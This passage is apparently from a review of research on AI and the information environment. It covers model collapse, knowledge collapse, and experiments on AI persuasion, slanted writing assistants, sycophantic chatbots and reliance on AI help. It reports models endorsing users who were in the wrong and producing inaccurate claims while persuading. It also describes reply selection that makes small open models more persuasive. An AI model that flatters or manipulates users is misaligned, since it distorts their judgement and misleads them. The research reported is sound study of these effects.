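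Rare information is also lost first when developers repeatedly train AI models on the output of earlier models. Model collapse is the resulting loss of variety and accuracy. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. In the early stage, a model loses the rarest parts of the original data. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less. The paper traces the process to three sources of error: finite samples, models that may be unable to represent the data exactly, and imperfect training methods.

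Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. If 1% of the items in a large collection concern an obscure dialect, a random sample of 100 items will miss the dialect about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the dialect cannot reproduce it, so later models trained only on that model's output cannot learn it either.

The same happens to the spread of a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose someone draws *M* numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new one to them, draws *M* numbers from that, and so on. Maximum likelihood, a common fitting method, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It tends to underestimate the variance because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sampled numbers better than the true mean does. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*M* each round. With *M* = 100,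 the expected variance is 99% of the original after one round and 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 rounds.

Correcting the underestimate does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 when each round uses unbiased estimates, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves collapse for the normal distribution, for samples of three or more. This happens because errors multiply. If the variance falls by half in one round and rises by half in the next, three quarters is left, even though the two errors seem to cancel.

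How quickly variety is lost depends heavily on the sample size. With 10,000 numbers per round instead of 100, 99% of the expected variance remains after 100 rounds. Developers now train language models on trillions of words, so a general loss of variety would be very slow based on this statistical model alone. But there may be only a hundred pages about an obscure subject, and a language model could lose the variety in those pages long before anyone noticed a change elsewhere.

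Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model with 125 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text and began to produce sentences that the original model would almost never have written. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reprints an example in which a prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

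That last result anticipated the main reply, which is that the calculation above assumes each round's output replaces everything before it, whereas old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens when new data replace the old and when they are added to it, for a model that fits a straight-line relationship. If the data are replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times the error of the first. If they accumulate, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total when they arrive, and the squared error they add shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never exceeds π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value.

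Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in small language models trained on children's stories and in models of molecules. In a third test, on pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. The later pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Average error can therefore stay bounded even as uncommon features disappear.

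For the bell curve, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that if the original sample had 100 numbers and all data accumulate, at least 98% of the expected variance remains after any number of rounds. When each round's data replace the previous data, 37% remains after 100 rounds. The paper also shows that adding a fixed share of new real data in each round, however small, eventually leads the model back to the true distribution, even if the real data aren't labeled.

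The error may take a very long time to shrink, though. When less than half of the new data is synthetic, the error in the estimated mean falls about as fast as it would with only real data, where doubling the data halves the squared error. When 90% of the new data is synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10^15 times as much. Turgeman and Tirer saw broadly similar behaviour in a small image generator, except that with a large synthetic share it eventually stopped improving. Sorting real data from synthetic data is therefore most useful when most of the data is synthetic but real data still arrives in meaningful amounts.

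All of this assumes that "real" data comes from people who learned about the world independently of the model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It simulates chatbots that look up documents before answering, and finds that their answers narrow when the documents repeat the chatbot's own earlier answers. This can happen without retraining. A person who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them could add the chatbot's answer to the documents it later looks up, and no AI-text detector would flag the article, because a human wrote it. However, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when text passes repeatedly through one unchanged model, the variety of sentences can increase.

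### When people stop looking things up

Peterson's own model is about people who rely on AI. A community wants to know the full range of some body of knowledge, including its rare parts. Peterson represents this range as a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Each person either pays the full price to sample from the whole range or pays less for an AI answer, which comes from near the centre. People choose based on their own expected gain, but whatever they find also adds to the public stock of knowledge. Peterson estimates that stock from the 100 most recent samples.

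Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI answers cost as much as a full search, 0.22 if they cost 20% less and 0.40 if they cost 50% less. The distance arises because people collect too many answers from the middle of the range, even though none of the answers is false.

This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that AI answers come from the centre of the distribution, which may not be true of a system that searches specialist archives when asked. The second is that the community forgets, since only the latest 100 samples count. A community with good libraries would be closer to the accumulating version of model collapse, where old knowledge remains available. Peterson adds that people who know how valuable rare knowledge can be will make the effort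 to look for it, which reduces the harm. However, they may learn its value only by coming across some.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a more drastic result without assuming that AI answers are narrow. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. That addition is too small to affect the doctor's own results, so no doctor studies in order to make it. AI gives accurate advice about the particular case, so doctors study less. They then add too little general knowledge to replace what goes out of date as the world changes.

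Whether the decline reinforces itself depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. General knowledge makes effort more rewarding, so people try less when it is scarce. When the stock of knowledge *X* is near zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people make falls only to a half, which is more than is needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

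When the elasticity is above the critical value of 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep a high level of it as long as AI advice is not too accurate, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Once the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, every society in the model ends with none. Below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, beyond some point, making the advice more accurate leaves people worse off in the long run, even though each person is right to use it.

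Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could withhold AI advice until knowledge has recovered and then keep the advice deliberately imprecise. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of their model, calls imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to choose the less accurate of two systems to protect medical knowledge in general. The critique does support the other remedy, better sharing of what people learn, which always helps in the model.

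The collapse to zero depends on assumptions that are easy to dispute. One is that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, but a patient with the right prescription may recover even if nobody understands why. Another is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out that it can do so when a machine can check the answers, as in games and formal proofs. When they allow for this, a low but positive level of knowledge replaces the state of zero knowledge. The critique adds that they did not measure the elasticity on which their main result depends. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and does not overlap with the next, so there are no grandparents to pass on what they know. Robbins thinks including them would change the conditions for collapse.

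People may also notice when AI advice fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox. In this older puzzle about learning, copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the knowledge is still correct, and the population ends up doing no better than if nobody had copied. The paradox persisted in the simulation when people could copy from an AI system, but disappeared if those who got a bad answer then learned for themselves. This is a strong reply where mistakes are obvious, as when a program will not run, but a weaker one for a question of history or a long-term investment, where someone may never discover that the answer was wrong.

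The design of an AI system also affects how well people learn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that pools people's beliefs and then influences them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Separate systems for particular places or topics improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse at learning about at least one thing.

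These models show that harm is possible without intent. Most of them include nobody who means harm, and even a fake that helps a guilty mayor may have been made as a joke. They cannot show how large the harm is, because the results depend so heavily on the inputs. After 100 rounds, the same bell curve keeps 99% or 37% of its expected variance, depending on the sample size. A society with very little general knowledge recovers if the elasticity of effort is 3.9 and loses the rest if it is 4.1, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth.

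## Experiments on deliberate persuasion by AI

Experiments can measure how far an AI system changes people's opinions when somebody has told it to, which is one of the numbers that such models leave open. Researchers usually recruit people through a paid survey site and divide them into groups at random. One group reads a text by an AI system, or chats with one, that argues for a position the researchers have chosen. A control group reads nothing on the subject or chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates how far they agree with the position, and in many studies they also rate it beforehand. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their later ratings is very probably due to the AI system.

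Researchers report this difference in percentage points but calculate it in different ways. Some researchers average people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a fifth of the group moved by 50. Others count the share of people who agree, so a 10-point effect means ten more supporters in every hundred people. The table of persuasion experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mixes several measures, so a bigger number in it does not necessarily mean a more persuasive system.

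*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment comparing AI-written propaganda with real propaganda. The team took six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, a sentence or two from each article and some unrelated propaganda as a guide to style, and had it write three new articles on each topic. In a survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4% of people who had read nothing on a topic agreed with the original article's main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among people who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's version.

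The safety report's table gives 21.2 points for the AI articles. That figure excludes 2 of the 18 because they failed to make the intended claim. A propagandist would presumably discard those, so 21.2 is a fair estimate for a person working with the model and 19.1 for the model alone. The topics probably made both kinds of article more persuasive. One claim, for example, was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico, and few Americans can have had a settled view on that.

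### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word text. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the gap in the British experiment was only about three points, which is easy to miss without a very large sample.

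Model size mattered less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. That difference probably came from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product.

Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, this model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. They applied this method to a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Developers without the most computing power can therefore also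 build persuasive chatbots.

Models told to argue with facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Personalising the messages, by giving the model details about the person or training it on such details, added less than half a point on average and never more than one. This supports the doubts Simon, Altay and Mercier had raised about tailored messages.

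Across prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

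The errors do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but changed no more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors may occur because a model pressed for more and more facts runs short of accurate ones.

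Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no benefit overall. The instruction slightly increased the persuasive effect of three models but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 points to 12.7. None of the chatbots refused to try to persuade people.

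### Firm beliefs and real candidates

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than tax policy, because believers have often heard the objections already. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI model had lowered belief in such theories among 2,190 participants, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), used the same procedure. Each participant describes a theory, a model turns it into a single statement for the participant to rate, and the chatbot then argues against that statement. One of the follow-up's two studies used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that talked to an AI about something else.

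Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Someone who knows how to use a chatbot to correct a false belief among a million people could use much the same software to spread one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments that measured participants' belief before a conversation with a chatbot, after it, and again after researchers had told them the truth. In one experiment, participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it.

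Voters' views of well-known politicians are harder to shift than their views on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with more than 2,300 people, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). That is roughly four times the usual effect of an advertisement, but few people changed how they planned to vote, as Science News reported.

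Telling a model to be truthful did not ensure accuracy. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, pointed out that even under such instructions, AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". A chatbot with poorer information about one side could therefore mislead that side's audience more often.

### Machines against people

How much danger AI persuasion adds depends partly on whether AI persuades better than people do. In OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o's voice, conversations with the model were 65% as persuasive as conversations with a person, and almost none of the effect remained a week later (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that Claude models were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign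 advertisements.

In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models had become more persuasive than an advocate's video by August 2025. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower, in-state college fees by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. They also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation as the earlier Claude models, so better arguments may explain only part of the gain.

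Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so it is hard to say when persuasion has harmed someone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz. The 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. The chat partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

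People who worked alone answered 70% of questions correctly. When a partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points if the partner was Claude and 7.8 if it was a person. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15.1 points with Claude and 7.8 with a person. A follow-up found that another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear advantage over people overall but was better than people at misleading.

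Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points over a human partner on the first question, by about one point per question. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterward. So people can learn to distrust a chatbot, at least where they know enough to notice that it is wrong, which would be harder on topics such as immigration or taxation.

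*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the first two studies, none of the 275 people who competed against the models, debaters or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

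Most of the advantage came from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The models in this contest won even though they used fewer words that convey certainty, such as "completely", than the debaters did. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude persuaded people by sounding certain with such words.

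The experiment does not show how the models would do outside text chats between strangers. People speak faster than they type, and a doctor or an old friend has advantages that a debating champion in the experiment could not have.

Changing a survey answer costs nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to give up money. They had Claude and 18 professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

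In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions that participants could sign with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI model made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue, which worked well for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

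One reason may be that the two effects came from different people. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. A campaign could use a chatbot to mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this effect. For the same reason, nobody can convert a 10-point change of opinion into a number of votes.

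### From the survey to the electorate

Almost everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid for it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found it hard to attract an audience elsewhere. They spent $200 advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. They then advertised a $1 payment to anyone who would chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

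They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues estimated that each persuaded voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with video advertisements, but they assumed that advertisements keep 1% of their survey effect and that chatbots keep all of it. If advertisements kept 14%, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots. Chen and colleagues also warn that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than the survey participants did.

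Participants also usually hear only one side. In an election, the other party could run its own chatbot, and two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out. Even a few words against the persuader can weaken its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, it was less convincing to people who had reason to think it politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning before the conversation gave some protection. Knowing that the persuader is a machine may not be enough, since Chen, Kalla and colleagues found a chatbot equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human.

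The effects also fade. In the large British experiment, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. About a third of the effect on views of candidates lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did the longest follow-up, returning to their participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

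The 1.9 points that remained suggest that some of the persuasion was real, because people who were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep it up for months. An actual campaign could also talk to the same person several times, but no experiment has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how these limits combine. Suppose a million American adults see the advertisement that offers $1 for a chat about college fees for immigrants. If they respond as the 8,253 did, 0.885% of them will have a conversation. In the survey by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, treatment raised support by about 13 points at first and about 5 points a month later, so 38% of the effect lasted. The number of extra supporters after a month is then:

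1,000,000 × 0.00885 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 440

The 13-point effect in the survey shrinks to 0.04 points among the people who saw the advertisement. If the experts' 14% for video also applied to chatbots, only about 60 supporters would remain. By far the largest reduction comes from the small share of people who start a conversation, which fits the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*.

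If the million people already discussed politics with a chatbot, and the company running it made it argue for the lower fees, the 0.00885 would become 1 and the same calculation would give about 49,000 extra supporters. These experiments are therefore most informative about a determined actor who already has an audience, such as the company behind a popular chatbot.

Such a company could shift opinion without trying to. In the experiments, quickly supplying relevant claims moved opinions most reliably, and a chatbot does this whenever it answers an ordinary question. If its answers lean one way, for whatever reason, they could move opinion in that direction.

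## Experiments on everyday use and on feeds

Experiments on everyday use test whether AI help with ordinary tasks, such as finishing a sentence, changes people who aren't looking to be persuaded and whom usually nobody is trying to persuade. Researchers often build in a slant or a habit of flattery themselves so that they know exactly how one group's experience differed from another's. But the participants are doing an ordinary task, and the same slant could have come from a model's training without anyone choosing it.

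### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media is good and in the other that it is bad.

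People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's position. They did most of the writing themselves, with 63% of their sentences written without its help and only 11.5% accepted whole. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Bengio and colleagues list the shift in opinion as 13 points rather than 10 in their table of persuasion experiments. Only 10% of participants who already shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who did not, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

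A slanted AI writing assistant changes people's opinions only partly by giving them arguments they had not thought of. In the first of two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some used a slanted assistant, some first read its arguments as a list, and some had neither. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the assistant moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which was more than the list did.

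About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. The group that accepted nothing therefore probably had a higher share of opponents of testing than the control group, which would have made a shift in favour of testing harder to detect.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinions. A brief warning had given some protection against chatbots that argued openly. People can easily recognise an open argument as somebody else's, but when an assistant finishes their sentence, they may mistake its suggestion for their own thought.

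Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The shift in views would have to last until election day and change votes, and neither study measured whether it does. The AI's slant was also probably stronger than that of most commercial products. In the first study, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the AI suggested supported the assigned side.

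*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) offers a stricter standard for when an AI system has formed somebody's belief. The person must hold the belief because of the system's output, reason or act on it, and keep doing so over time and in other situations. The writing experiments give good evidence for the first condition but little for the last.

A slant can also develop without anyone designing it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. An algorithm trained on slightly biased human judgements exaggerated the bias. When participants saw its answers, they changed their own in about 33% of the cases where it disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with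 it also made their own judgements more biased. The task was simple and had little to do with politics, but it shows how an algorithm can amplify a small human bias and pass it back to people.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

A slanted assistant pushes all its users the same way, whereas a sycophantic one tends to push each user further in the direction they already lean.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

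Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, which gives its maker a commercial reason to leave it as it is.

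These figures measure the gap between approval and disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. People discussing a conflict from their own lives may also have been in the right, in which case the approving chatbot gave the better advice. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using imagined conflicts that Reddit readers had already judged, and they found larger effects.

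Distrusting a flatterer may not make people safer. In one of the experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

Studies of single conversations cannot measure the effects of regular use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of those three weeks, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. This matters for the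 information environment because users who consult a chatbot instead of friends and relatives lose advice from people who sometimes know what they have left out of the story and can object.

The same tendency affects politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot based on GPT-4o in the first experiment, and abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5 in the second.

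An average can hide this kind of change. Suppose 50 people rate their support for gun control at 70 out of 100 and another 50 rate theirs at 30. If a sycophantic chatbot moves everyone 5 points further from the middle, the average stays at 50, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect, even though the gap between the two sides had grown from 40 points to 50.

### Help that replaces practice

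Accurate and impartial help may still leave people less able to manage without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 15 problems with fractions. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, then lost access to it without warning. On the last three, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%. A control group that worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

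The comparison was unfair to the AI group, as the researchers acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

In a second experiment, the researchers selected participants using a test taken without AI, which left 585 people. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, a gap of 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu, Christian and colleagues report that the overall pattern also appeared in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. The evidence that AI help hurts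 later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

How people used the help seems to matter. The 61% who said they mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use GPT-5, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, although they had done about as well as the others beforehand. Liu, Christian and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 during maths practice. This hurt the students' later performance without AI, but a version designed to guide them did less harm.

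The simplest explanation is that the control group got more practice. If so, 15 minutes with GPT-5 did not damage anyone's abilities, and a little practice might close the gap. Participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they had no financial reason to try. Evidence about experienced workers is scarcer. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI, but the study was not randomised, so something else may have changed in those months.

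Reduced effort can also let errors through. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelling data were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Yang and colleagues proposed a chain of effects leading from offloading to persuasion, and this is one of them. A direct test would check whether people who are less practised because of AI help are also easier to persuade.

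### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get one idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and some none. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without AI ideas.

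Every writer could reasonably have wanted the help, but readers of the whole collection got less variety. Examining any single story would not reveal this, because similarity only shows when stories are compared.

Which model people write with may matter as much as whether they use one. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike, possibly because the extra training taught it to give answers that people tend to prefer, which may be less varied. With only 38 writers, the result is tentative.

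When AI suggestions make people's writing more alike, one group may change more than another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) compared 118 people in India and the United States. The two groups' writing became more alike mostly because the suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles.

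*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing a few examples. The researchers then showed their ideas to later participants as examples. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied rather than more alike, although individual ideas were no more creative.

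The results may differ because AI replaced different sources of ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the control group relied on their own imaginations, which vary a great deal, while those with AI help drew on the same model. In the other experiment, people were already copying one another, and ChatGPT brought in ideas from outside. If this explanation is right, AI should reduce a culture's variety most where people would otherwise have worked independently.

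### Calling a true story fake

A lie can damage trust without using AI. In the earlier example of the mayor and the bribe, a guilty politician escapes if voters think convincing fakes are common enough. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether real voters respond this way, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

Participants learned about a real politician's scandal from a written report or a video. Some then read a denial written by the researchers. One kind of denial appealed to uncertainty, claiming that there is so much misinformation that nobody can tell what is true. Another appealed to loyalty, blaming the story on opponents trying to damage the politician. For comparison, other participants read an apology or were given no response.

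After a written report, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did, and they worked across party lines. After a video, they had little effect. In the terms of the earlier formula, people behaved as if a false written report was quite likely and a fake video was not. That was sensible when the researchers collected their data, but it may not be now, because realistic video generators have become widely available since the article appeared in early 2024. Video may therefore protect less against a false denial than it did then.

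The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media. This is evidence against the idea that each false denial slightly lowers everyone's trust, at least in the short run. But survey participants read only one denial each, far fewer than the dozens a citizen may hear. After hearing many, people might come to doubt genuine evidence, or they might learn to ignore politicians who always call it fake.

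### Changing the feed

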